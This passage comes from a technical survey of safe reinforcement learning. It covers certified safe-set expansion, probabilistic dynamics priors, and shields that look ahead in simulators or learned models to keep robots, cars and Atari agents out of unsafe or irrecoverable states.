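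The largest safe set on the paper's grid, which has a spacing of 0.2, reaches 8.8. From there, three full jumps to the left take the robot to 8.4, 7.2 and 3.6, and a shorter one brings it back to firm ground. To extend the set beyond 4.5, the algorithm needs more observations. A jump of 0 at 3 leaves the robot at 3, so a jump of 1.5 from there must land between 1.5 and 4.5. That jump is safe to try and takes the robot to 4.5. There it can safely try a jump of −3, which lands it at 2.25. This observation moves the right-hand edge of the safe set from 4.5 to 5.625.

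The constant L_s largely determines how far from an observed state other states can be certified as safe. Its value of 3 is the steepest slope over all actions, and only the largest jumps attain it. For the action −3, the slope is at most 1.5. With 1.5 in place of 3, the transitions f(3, −3) = 0 and f(−3, 3) = 0 would certify every state strictly between −9 and 9 as safe, without new trials.

The safe set grows more slowly but stays correct if L_s is too large, whereas the guarantee fails if L_s is too small. With L_s = 1, the same calculation would admit states up to 6, then 9, then 12, including some where the robot is stuck for good.

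### Choosing the next experiment

The algorithm selects the action expected to shrink the sets F(s, a) most per step. For each candidate action, it calculates how much each possible outcome would shrink these sets over all state-action pairs. It averages these reductions, treating the outcomes as equally likely, and divides by the number of steps the experiment takes, including travel. The robot travels only by transitions it has already recorded, so only the experiment itself has an uncertain outcome, and every possible outcome lies in the safe set.

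Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule of reducing uncertainty with three others and found that it worked best. On muddy ground, completely random exploration reduced uncertainty quickly because it made large jumps, but it ended in an unsafe state after only a few actions. Choosing randomly among safe actions avoided this, but learning was slow. Choosing the action with the largest expected growth of the safe set started well but later fell behind even random choice among safe actions.

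In a second environment, the robot could jump at most 0.3 on hills that grew steeper away from the centre, and the largest safe set ran from −6.6 to 6.6. The rule designed to grow the set extended it to −6.2 on one side but only to 1.7 on the other, then kept the robot near the limit it had reached, even in a run of 2,000 actions. The rule that reduced uncertainty again did best, but no method found the whole safe set within 600 actions. The robot did not crash under random exploration, because its jumps were small and the inner slopes pushed it back towards the centre. Random exploration even led to faster learning than choosing randomly among safe actions, so the benefit of caution depends on how easily an agent can get trapped in the environment.

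### Where the expansion gets stuck

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs L_s and L_a in advance, and that it would lose its certainty if it learned them during exploration. These constants can be hard to supply. In the experiment with the hills, the slope increases without limit, so no single L_s holds everywhere. The value used there, 1.4, holds only up to about 7.5 from the centre. We can work out this limit from the formula for the hills, but not from a black box.

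Both test environments have one-dimensional states, and even the muddy line needed 101 states and 121 actions. In more dimensions, the algorithm runs into the same scaling problem as a grid, because it has to explore the whole edge of the safe set, where the number of states grows exponentially with the dimension.

The theorem also assumes finite sets, but a real robot can land between two grid points. Showing that the grid points inside a ball are safe does not show that the points between them are safe, so a continuous system needs an additional margin.

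The starting set also needs to be wide enough. Suppose the starting set for the braking car from the earlier sections contains only the parked states. The possible outcomes of any untried action normally include at least a slightly moving car, which is outside the set, so the agent can never justify moving off and the set never grows. Including a range of low speeds avoids this problem, but growth remains difficult near the true boundary. Full braking leaves the car's spare distance unchanged, so a car that starts near the edge of the safe set also lands near the edge, where there is little room for uncertainty. By contrast, one jump on the muddy ground could take the robot from the edge of its safe set to the middle.

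### Learning from yes-or-no labels

Besides using a Lipschitz constant, one can limit which environments are possible by specifying the candidate safety rules directly. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) assume that an unknown rule from a known class labels every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. For example, the class might contain every rule that separates safe from unsafe inputs with a straight line. They also assume that the agent has one policy that always acts safely, such as a cleaning robot's policy of staying still.

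Between episodes, the agent can ask a person to label actions in states it has visited, including actions it did not take. It discards every rule that contradicts a label. If all the remaining rules classify an action as safe, the action is safe. If only some do, the agent avoids the action until it has a label. Bıyık and colleagues' method constructs its sets of possible outcomes in the same way, with transition functions in place of safety rules.

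Unlike a measurement, a yes-or-no label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, not how far away it is. Everything between the nearest safe and unsafe examples may therefore remain in doubt. To resolve this efficiently, the algorithm temporarily replaces the task's reward with a reward for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a policy that visits these states while taking only actions already known to be safe.

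If the assumptions hold, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. The number of episodes needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

Bennett and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial task with 21 hidden states, four actions and episodes of five steps. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, it took no unsafe actions and came close to the best possible return. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. PPO, a standard algorithm without safety measures, reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions.

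This method leaves the problem of irrecoverable states to the person who supplies the labels. The known policy must have a safe action available in every state, so any action that leads into a trap must be labeled "unsafe". For the braking car, that person would need to know the braking distance to label coasting as unsafe when the car is 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s.

### Replacing the Lipschitz bound with a statistical prior

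Two methods from 2026 use a probabilistic model of the dynamics, which lets them handle systems with many more dimensions. Both assume that the true dynamics differ from an initial model, or from zero, by a function whose complexity is at most a known number B. A kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, defines this complexity. After each episode, both methods fit a Gaussian process to the data to get a range of plausible dynamics that contains the true ones with high probability.

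*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also assumes known Lipschitz constants and a cautious policy that meets the safety limit under all dynamics the initial model allows. The limit is a budget d on the expected total discounted cost of an episode. The cautious policy could come from a simulator or old data.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent accepts a forecast of 3 but not one of 5. The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The new policy then receives only a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy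 would earn from there, so training favours better behaviour that needs no intervention.

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. A second theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning relative to the best safe policy. For suitable kernels, this loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

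On five simulated tasks, the method's average cost over batches of 128 runs stayed within the budget throughout training. The method also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 Hz, that had to drive around three tyres. Over five repetitions, it earned roughly double the reward of the cautious policy and its cost stayed within the budget. These experiments used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so they test the idea but not the exact conditions of the theorem.

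Vignola and colleagues, whose assumptions the previous section described, replace the pessimistic forecast with a set of sampled models. The algorithm draws M possible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics, and the reduction in the budget covers that difference. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs then meets the original budget on the real system.

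The number of samples this requires is at least

M = log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where n is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as the required match becomes closer. For n = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 8,900 even if φ(ζ) is zero. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

With these 30 samples, the algorithm stayed within the budget on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both. But the main experiments drew new random dynamics at every time step, while the theorem requires each sampled model to stay fixed. In a separate comparison, the sampling scheme from the theorem also produced no violations over five repetitions. On the race car, the algorithm used five neural networks and 25,000 transitions recorded in advance. It stayed within its budget for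 75 episodes in each of three repetitions, but that budget was set to allow light contact with the tyres.

Both methods allow contact with the tyres because they limit only the expected total cost, whereas Bıyık and colleagues guarantee a way back from every state the agent enters. Both 2026 papers leave constraints on individual states to future work.

The probability 1 − δ also depends on B. It covers the risk that noisy data mislead the model, but not the risk that B is too small or the kernel unsuitable. No finite amount of data from a black box can confirm B or a Lipschitz constant.

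A further difficulty is specific to deterministic environments. Both proofs assume that every transition includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If two models predict next states much less than σ apart, the noise blurs the difference, and the expected costs are nearly equal. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, the penalty for model uncertainty is therefore proportional to 1/σ. Vignola and colleagues reduce the budget by

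ζ × √n × T² × C/σ,

where T is the length of the episode and C is the largest cost of a single step. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.01, keeping this reduction below 1 requires a sampled model that matches the true dynamics to within 5 × 10⁻⁷. In a deterministic environment σ is zero, and both formulas divide by zero.

Vignola and colleagues note that Lipschitz assumptions on the dynamics, costs, rewards and policies can replace Gaussian noise. The data needed then grows exponentially with episode length, because small model errors can multiply at every step.

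## Looking ahead in the simulator before each action

Methods that grow a safe set have to infer what an untried action will do. With save-and-restore access, a method can try the action in the simulator and then restore the saved state, so it needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a noise model.

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Save-and-restore access makes it easy to build one that prevents immediate crashes. Deciding how far to look ahead is harder, because an action can lead to an irrecoverable state long before the crash.

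### A bounded search for Atari games

Giacobbe and colleagues built a shield of this kind for Atari games, which they call a bounded-prescience shield. It uses the emulator, a rule that labels each state as safe or unsafe, and a trained agent that ranks all the available actions. For a search depth of H steps, it chooses each action as follows:

1. Save the state and let the agent play on for H steps. If every state along the way is safe, restore the saved state and take the agent's action.
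2. Otherwise, go back and try other sequences of actions. Forbid every action that does not begin at least one safe sequence of H steps.
3. Of the remaining actions, take the one the agent ranks highest.
4. If no action remains, take the agent's original choice after all.

Whenever a safe sequence of H steps exists, the agent takes the first action of such a sequence. Giacobbe and colleagues call this property bounded safety. It is certain to hold because the emulator is deterministic and the search runs the game itself rather than a model of it. A sequence also counts as safe if the game ends before H steps without reaching an unsafe state.

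The paper defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games to test how safely trained agents play without a shield. The labels come from the life counter, the score or the colours of particular pixels. In Assault, for example, firing too often overheats the player's gun and costs a life, and a heat bar on the screen shows how close the gun is to overheating. The pixel rules took the most work to write, and the paper describes them as the most prone to mistakes, which matter because a shield can only prevent violations that its labels cover.

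Some of the properties should be easy to satisfy. The paper calls a property "shallow" if a safe strategy still exists at some point in the 10 frames before any violation. Avoiding overheating is shallow, since the player can always stop firing. Other properties are "minimal", meaning that an agent has to satisfy them to reach even 10% of a human reference score. For example, a bowling ball must not miss all the pins.

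The study tested seven sets of trained agents from five learning algorithms. An agent satisfied a property only if its runs from all 30 start states were safe, which happened in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent. For example, all the agents overheated the gun in Assault. Only 4 properties held for all agents, and 3 of those were minimal, so agents probably learned them as a by-product of learning to score.

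In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were, which suggests that violations came from consistent agent behavior rather than chance. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. The paper's conclusion describes violations as relatively rare, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Giacobbe and colleagues then added the shield, with H = 5, to agents from two of the algorithms, DQN and IQN. Without retraining, both satisfied all the shallow properties in every run. The shield also eliminated violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But 26 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN had no safe runs with or without the shield.

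### Why a short search fails

Suppose the braking car can accelerate, coast or brake fully, and the agent always prefers to coast. It starts 9.75 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with a shield that searches five steps ahead. The car needs 4 m to stop, but the shield allows it to coast for 20 steps, until it is 1.75 m from the wall. The only safe five-step sequence left is then full braking throughout, which brings the car exactly to the wall, still moving at 3 m/s.

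The fourth rule of the algorithm makes the crash worse. After one step of braking, the car is 1.36 m from the wall and moving at 3.8 m/s, and another five steps of full braking would carry it 1.65 m. The search finds no safe action, so the shield returns control to the agent, and the car coasts into the wall at 3.8 m/s. If the shield had kept braking, the car would have hit the wall at 3 m/s. Both shields satisfy bounded safety, because it constrains the shield only while a safe sequence of actions exists.

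A deeper search makes the car brake earlier, but the number of action sequences grows as n^H, where n is the number of actions and H is the search depth. The Atari emulator has 18 actions, which gives 18^H sequences.

| Search depth H | Shortest distance with a safe sequence, at 4 m/s | Impact speed with full braking from there | Sequences with 3 actions | Sequences with 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
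| 5 | 1.75 m | 3 m/s | 243 | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 3 m | 2 m/s | 59,049 | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| 15 | 3.75 m | 1 m/s | 14 million | 6.7 × 10^18 |
| 20 | 4 m | none | 3.5 billion | 1.3 × 10^25 |

These are worst cases, because the search can stop at the first safe sequence and abandon a sequence as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The shield also keeps a record of unsafe sequences from one time step to the next. Even so, Giacobbe and colleagues found that its relative computational overhead grew exponentially with H.

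A bounded search gives full safety if H is large enough. Suppose every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within K steps, whatever the agent does. A search of K + 1 steps then covers the proposed action and the K steps after it, so it never allows an action that leads to an irrecoverable state. For the car at 4 m/s, K is 20, so the search needs 21 steps, compared with 151 at 30 m/s.

In a black box, K is unknown and cannot be determined from a search that finds no violation. Calling a property shallow is a human judgement that K is small. For some properties K is clearly not small. In the bowling game, for example, the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins.

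### Handing over to a backup policy

A shield can check whether one particular policy stays safe forever, rather than whether some sequence of actions stays safe for a while. Bastani (2019) proposed this approach, called model predictive shielding, for deterministic systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. It needs a backup policy and a set of safe states that is invariant under that policy. For the car, the backup policy can be full braking and the invariant set can be the parked states.

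At each time step, the shield does the following:

1. From the current state s, simulate the agent's proposed action to get the next state s'.
2. From s', simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If this simulated run, or rollout, reaches the invariant set without a violation, take the agent's action.
4. If the rollout breaks the constraint, or has not reached the invariant set in time, take the backup policy's action in s instead.

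Call a state recoverable if the backup policy reaches the invariant set from it, within N steps and without a violation. An induction proves that the system is always in a recoverable state if it starts in one. There are two cases:

- The shield takes the agent's action. It has just checked that the next state is recoverable.
- The shield takes the backup action. The current state is recoverable, so the backup policy's path from it leads safely into the invariant set. In a deterministic environment, the real step follows that path, and the next state is one step closer to the set. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup policy keeps it there.

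Either way the next state is recoverable, and no recoverable state breaks the constraint, so a violation never occurs.

In an earlier example, a car that started 10.1 m from the wall braked one step too late. With the shield, it coasts until it is 4.1 m away. Coasting for another step would take it to 3.7 m, which is too close to stop in the simulator, so the shield brakes. Once the car has slowed to 1 m/s, there is just enough room to coast for one more step. The shield allows this, then stops the car exactly at the wall. The shield works without a preset braking distance because it uses simulator rollouts to check whether the car can still stop in time.

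The proof does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so the shield can protect a policy during training as well as afterwards. The proof does not require a good backup policy either. A poor one makes more rollouts fail, so the shield rejects more of the agent's actions, but rejecting them does not cause a crash. Bastani notes that, for the same reason, the shield can safely stop a check that takes too long and treat it as a failure.

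The proof requires a recoverable starting state, an invariant set, and a simulator that matches the system exactly. Bastani assumes that the system starts inside the invariant set. On a real robot, the shield also needs an accurate enough estimate of the current state to load into the simulator, and any mismatch between simulator and robot invalidates the induction. Some methods look ahead in a model learned from data instead, which adds the model's errors.

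The check follows one path instead of a tree. For the car at 4 m/s, it takes at most 21 simulated steps, whereas a full search of similar depth would cover billions of sequences. The 21 steps represent 2.1 seconds of driving and must finish within one 0.1-second time step, so the simulator must run at least 21 times faster than real time.

Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of vertical. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without the shield and travelled further than with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned policy without the shield was in an unsafe state almost all the time, while the shielded policy was always safe. A version of the shield whose backup policy could only balance the pole near the upright position was also safe, but the cart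 barely moved.

The check needs only a simulator, but finding the cart's invariant set required its equations of motion. The slightest disturbance topples a pole balanced exactly upright, so that single position is not a usable target. Bastani therefore designed a linear feedback controller and computed a region around the upright position that the cart and pole never leave under that controller. The computation shows that a certain function of the state does not increase anywhere in the region, by writing this condition as a polynomial and expressing the polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This method requires polynomial equations of motion. The cart's are not polynomial, so Bastani used an approximation and acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee does not hold in that case.

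### Finding an invariant set from a repeated state

In a deterministic simulator with finitely many states, one can find an invariant set without equations by running the backup policy until the full state repeats exactly. If the policy depends only on that state, the repeat means that the rollout has entered a loop, and the states in the loop form an invariant set. If no state up to the first repeat breaks the constraint, the backup policy is safe for all time from the rollout's starting state.

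The shield can accept the agent's action if the backup rollout enters a loop within N steps without a violation. The induction still works because following the rollout for one step either brings the system closer to the loop or moves it along the loop, so the next check never needs more steps to find a repeat.

A situation can be permanently safe even if the game never comes to rest. Suppose an enemy patrols a corridor every 90 frames while the player stands still out of its reach. If nothing else changes, the game repeats every 90 frames, and the shield can classify standing still as permanently safe. It can detect the loop without storing all the states by running two copies of the simulator from the same point, one taking two steps for each step of the other, and comparing them after each round. If they are ever in the same state after the start, the rollout has entered a loop, and the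 faster copy has already visited every state in the loop.

Two states count as the same only if they match exactly in every part, including hidden simulator variables, the state of any random number generator, and anything the policy stores, such as the last few frames.

Clocks often delay or prevent a return to an earlier state. A 16-bit frame counter in a game running at 60 frames per second takes about 18 minutes to return to its starting value, so no full state can repeat sooner. A simulator that stores the elapsed time as an ever-growing number may never repeat a state. Ignoring the clock is valid only if nothing else in the simulator depends on it, and no finite number of queries to a black box can establish that.

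An Atari game has finitely many states, so every endless rollout must eventually repeat one. But the game's 128 bytes of memory have 2^1024 possible values, or about 10^308, so the first repeat may come too late for any computer to reach. The shield therefore counts a rollout that has not repeated a state after N steps as a failure, which is safe but may make the shield overcautious.

If the task has a fixed end, the shield doesn't need to find a loop. It can run the backup policy until the end of the episode and check every state on the way. Giacobbe and colleagues treat the end of a game as a permanent safe state, which has the same effect. This is reasonable if the system really stops there, but not if the experimenter has set a time limit on something that would otherwise continue.

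### When the backup policy is too cautious

A shield can keep the system safe and still make the task impossible. Suppose the car has to drive over a 5 m wide level crossing, where stopping is forbidden. It is 4 m from the near edge and moving at 4 m/s. If it coasts for one more step and then brakes, it will stop 0.4 m inside the crossing, so model predictive shielding rejects coasting and makes the car brake. The car stops at the edge and stays there, because starting again and then braking would also leave it on the crossing.

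Yet the agent could have crossed safely by coasting for 13 steps before braking, which would have stopped it 0.2 m beyond the far edge. The shield does not find this plan because it only checks plans that switch to the backup policy after a single step.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem and compares model predictive shielding with gatekeeper, which tries many times for switching from the agent's policy to the backup policy. Gatekeeper simulates the plan with the longest time before the switch, then tries shorter times if that plan is unsafe. It lets the agent act if it finds any safe plan that begins with the agent's policy. Because it can try switching after one step, it accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

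The guarantee still holds after this change because the environment is deterministic. Once gatekeeper has found a safe plan, the rest of that plan stays safe, so gatekeeper can keep following it if it finds nothing better. Like the one-step check, this requires rollouts but no equations, as long as the invariant set is known.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods in two simulated tasks, using hand-designed controllers instead of learned agents. In the first, a robot had to travel along a hallway in which an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy sent the robot to a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car had to continue along a clear highway lane, and the backup policy changed to an empty lane further over. The comparison also included backup control barrier functions, which adjust the proposed action as little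 as possible while keeping the backup policy available. These functions need derivatives of the simulated path, so they are not strictly black-box.

| Method | Hallway: steps under the main controller | Hallway: reached the goal | Hallway: computing time per step | Highway: steps under the main controller | Highway: computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
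| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, plans checked in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, the barrier function and model predictive shielding kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited there once, let the obstacle pass, and went on to the goal. The figures are averages over only five trials per task, and in both tasks the backup manoeuvre takes the system away from where it needs to go. Gatekeeper's advantage could be much smaller with a backup policy that slows the car down in its own lane.

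The extra freedom requires more computing time. In the hallway, gatekeeper could look up to 10 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds and then simulate the backup policy for 12 seconds. If all 100 switching times fail only at the end of the backup simulation, one check simulates about 1,200 seconds of backup driving. The highway task needed less computation because the longest plan passed every time, so the search could stop after one attempt. Kim and colleagues point out that a short horizon or a coarse choice of switching times makes gatekeeper behave almost like model predictive shielding.

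In a deterministic simulator, a shield can also save computation by storing the states from which the backup policy has succeeded. If a later rollout under the same policy reaches a state identical to a stored one, the rest of the path is already known to be safe. This works well in games, where states often recur exactly, but it rarely helps in simulators with many continuous variables.

### Learning a better backup policy

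The backup policy determines how freely the agent can act. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) therefore trains it by reinforcement learning. The method, PS2-RL, starts with a small invariant set around a resting or cruising state. Within this set, a linear controller keeps the system safe. PS2-RL then trains a policy to bring the system into the set from as many other states as possible.

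The training objective assigns a value of β^N, with β slightly below 1, to a run that reaches the set safely after N steps, and a value of 0 to a run that breaks the constraint first. With β = 0.92, arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.43 and arriving after 20 steps is worth 0.19, so the policy learns to arrive safely and, where it can, quickly. The method doesn't require a proof that the learned policy always succeeds, because a rollout checks the policy from each state where its success matters.

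In the second stage, PS2-RL freezes the backup policy and trains the agent for its actual task. A final layer replaces each action with the closest one that satisfies the backup barrier conditions, which are safety constraints that limit how fast the current action may reduce the safety margins along the backup policy's path. The agent learns with this layer in place, so it can adapt to the corrections, whereas Bastani's learned policy was trained without the shield.

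Yun and colleagues tested the method on two tasks whose reference paths deliberately left the safe region. A simulated vehicle had to follow a curve that swung 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. A simulated quadrotor, with ten state variables, had to fly a vertical loop that peaked half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. For each task, they trained ten agents and ran each for 1,000 episodes. None of the 20,000 episodes contained a safety violation.

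On the vehicle task, the learned backup policy could recover from 33% of the states tested outside the small invariant set, compared with 23% for a hand-designed policy, and it reduced the typical sideways tracking error from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. For the quadrotor, the learned policy raised recovery from states near the ceiling from 35.5% to 69.3% and reduced the typical position error from 1.34 m to 0.59 m.

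Choosing an action took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle, which had a control period of 50 milliseconds, and 0.62 milliseconds for the quadrotor, which had a control period of 20 milliseconds. On one graphics processor, training took 40 minutes for the quadrotor's backup policy and almost 13 hours for the agent.

The guarantee applies only when the agent is used with the layer. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from a trained quadrotor agent, it crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, because it had learned to rely on the corrections instead of avoiding the ceiling itself. Adding the layer to an agent trained without it also prevented every violation, but training with the layer reduced the tracking errors by a further 41% to 45%.

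PS2-RL is not strictly black-box, because its layer has to compute how a small change in the current action would shift the whole backup path. The guarantee therefore assumes known equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the control u enters linearly. A differentiable simulator, which returns derivatives as well as next states, could supply the same information. But for a general simulator the resulting constraints would be approximate and need extra safety margins, and Yun and colleagues leave this version to future work.

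Training the backup policy, however, needs only transitions and a way to recognise the small invariant set and the unsafe states. A black-box method could therefore train a backup policy this way and use it with Bastani's yes-or-no check. It would lose the final layer's smooth corrections but would not need derivatives.

Yun and colleagues also tested model predictive shielding, and on the vehicle task only 97.8% of its episodes were safe. They suggest that rapid switching between the two policies caused the violations. But if the induction's assumptions hold, violations cannot occur however often the shield switches, so at least one assumption must have failed. The choice of starting states may explain the failure. Yun and colleagues selected states from which PS2-RL's backup policy could recover, but the shield used a different recovery policy. When that policy could not recover from a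 state, the shield applied its balancing controller without a guarantee of safety.

### A fallback policy without look-ahead

Some methods switch to a trusted fallback policy without simulating anything. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a wrapper that uses the agent's critic, the part of many learning algorithms that estimates the future reward from a given state. The wrapper stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. If the current estimate exceeds this reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the wrapper lets the agent act and raises the reference to the new estimate. Otherwise, it normally uses the fallback policy, though it may still let the agent act with a probability that shrinks over time.

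The wrapper needs no equations, derivatives or simulator during operation, so it is fully compatible with a black box. It guarantees that if the fallback policy approaches a chosen goal set from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε, the wrapped agent does too. However, Malaniya and colleagues state explicitly that the wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations.

The proof relies on the agent eventually ceasing to choose actions. Each time the critic's estimate allows the agent to act, the reference rises by at least ν. If the critic's output has an upper limit, this can happen only finitely often. The probabilities of the random exceptions add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many of those too. After the agent's last action, the fallback policy acts alone and approaches the goal as it would have without the agent.

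"Finitely often" can still mean thousands of times. In the paper's pendulum task, ν is about 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit is 0. If the first estimate were −100, the critic could allow the agent to act more than 6,400 times, while an episode lasts only 200 steps. The paper also derives bounds on how soon the system reaches the goal and stays near it, but these require further assumptions about the critic and the speed of the fallback policy.

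The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 100 runs per setting. On the pendulum, a well-trained agent finished in the goal set in 77% of runs, with an average return of −341, while the fallback policy finished there in every run, with an average return of −373. With a cautious setting, the wrapper also reached the goal in every run and improved the average return to −203. The wrapper was much less reliable with a poor agent and a permissive setting. In an underwater navigation task, a poorly trained agent reached the goal in 5% of runs and the fallback policy in all of them. With a setting meant to give the agent at least half of the steps, the wrapper reached the goal in only 45% of runs, because the fallback policy had too little time left.

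For a hard constraint, a more basic problem is the assumption that the fallback policy can reach the goal from every state the agent might put the system in. If the goal is to be parked in front of the wall, no policy can reach it when the car is 3.6 m away and moving at 4 m/s. Bastani's shield uses the simulator to keep the car out of such states, whereas the wrapper's theorem applies only if they do not exist.

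## Shields built from a learned model or from data

A shield can look ahead in a simulator only if it can save and restore the simulator's state at every decision. Real machines and simulators that can only restart do not allow this, so the shield must use a model or recorded data to predict what an action will do.

### A shield computed from a known model

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) introduced this kind of shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They build it from a finite-state abstract model of the environment and a safety automaton, a state machine that detects when the events of a run break a rule. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, illustrate the construction with a 100-litre water tank. An agent opens and closes a valve. At each step, 1 or 2 litres flow in if the valve is open and none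 if it is closed, while 0 or 1 litre flows out. The tank must never become empty or full, and at least three steps must pass between valve changes.

The model tracks the water level, and the automaton counts the steps since the last change. Together they define a game between the agent, which controls the valve, and an opponent, which chooses the inflow and outflow. The solution works backwards from the violations:

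1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as losing.
2. Mark every state in which the opponent can answer each of the agent's actions with a move to a losing state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

In the remaining states, the shield allows exactly the actions that avoid the losing states whatever the opponent does. For example, if a valve must stay open for three steps and can let in 6 litres in that time, the shield forbids opening it at 94 litres or more.

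In a deterministic environment, the opponent has only one possible move, so a state is losing if every action leads to a losing state. The barrier-learner's table uses the same rule.

No agent can cause a violation while such a shield is active, and the shield never interferes with an agent that would have been safe without it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates both properties. They hold only within the model, which nobody has at the start when the environment is a black box. For example, if the real valve lets in up to 3 litres per step, the shield still allows the agent to open it at 93 litres, which can overfill the tank.

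### Learning an automaton from past runs

Waga and colleagues learn the abstract model during training and regularly rebuild the shield from it. Their method, dynamic shielding, assumes that the same sequence of inputs always gives the same output. The inputs include the agent's actions and any environment moves that the shield can observe.

The method uses a variant of RPNI, a standard algorithm for inferring an automaton from examples. RPNI stores the recorded runs as a tree with a separate branch for each sequence of inputs, then merges nodes unless the runs show that they differ. Merging lets the shield generalise. If an action caused a crash after one sequence of inputs, the shield also blocks it after any other sequence that leads to the same merged node.

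The original algorithm merges two nodes unless a record contradicts the merge. Early in training there are few records, so the algorithm makes many false merges, and the resulting shield can block actions that the agent needs to explore. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the records contain the same sequence of inputs and outputs after both, and that sequence is longer than a threshold. The threshold is high while episodes are short, and typically falls as training goes on.

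A false merge can also hide a danger. Suppose the shield observes only whether the braking car from earlier sections has crashed. In its first run, the car starts 10 m from the wall and coasts at 4 m/s for 20 steps without crashing. The algorithm may merge the first two nodes of this run, because each is followed by at least 19 steps of safe coasting. The merged model contains a loop in which coasting is safe forever, but the real car is now 2 m from the wall and can no longer stop. This loop is only a guess based on matching outputs, unlike a loop found from an exact repeat of the full state. A later crash would contradict the merge and make the algorithm separate the nodes. Recording distance and speed would also help, but the model would then have more states to learn.

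The records do not cover actions the agent has not tried. The original construction would block them all, so Waga and colleagues treat an untried action as leading to an artificial safe state. The shield therefore blocks nothing at the start of training. By contrast, Bıyık and colleagues' method for growing a safe set allows an untried action only if every possible outcome is safe.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model gives the right output for every input sequence. They also argue that training becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually explores all the actions the shield allows and the episodes are long enough to cover all states. The argument does not bound the number of violations before then.

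Experiments on seven tasks compared dynamic shielding with ordinary reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an earlier shield that keeps the agent away from the area around known dangers. Each method was used to train 30 controllers per task, after any randomness the shield could not observe had been removed. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task, but the size of the improvement varied. In a car-racing task, it reduced the number of episodes in which the car left the road and kept spinning by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of undesired episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, which is still more collisions than most real robots would survive.

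Controllers trained with the shield usually earned more reward than those trained without it. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. But in the grid world it fell from 80% to 73%, probably because the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. Building and using the shield added as much as two and a half hours to a training run.

### Imagining the future in a learned world model

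For tasks with camera images, Waga and colleagues had to give their dynamic shield a simplified, discrete version of each observation. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) instead learn a model from the game screens. They use DreamerV2, a set of neural networks that compresses each screen into a short code, or latent state, and predicts how the code will change. They add a network that predicts safety costs, trained on the same labels Giacobbe and colleagues wrote for their bounded search.

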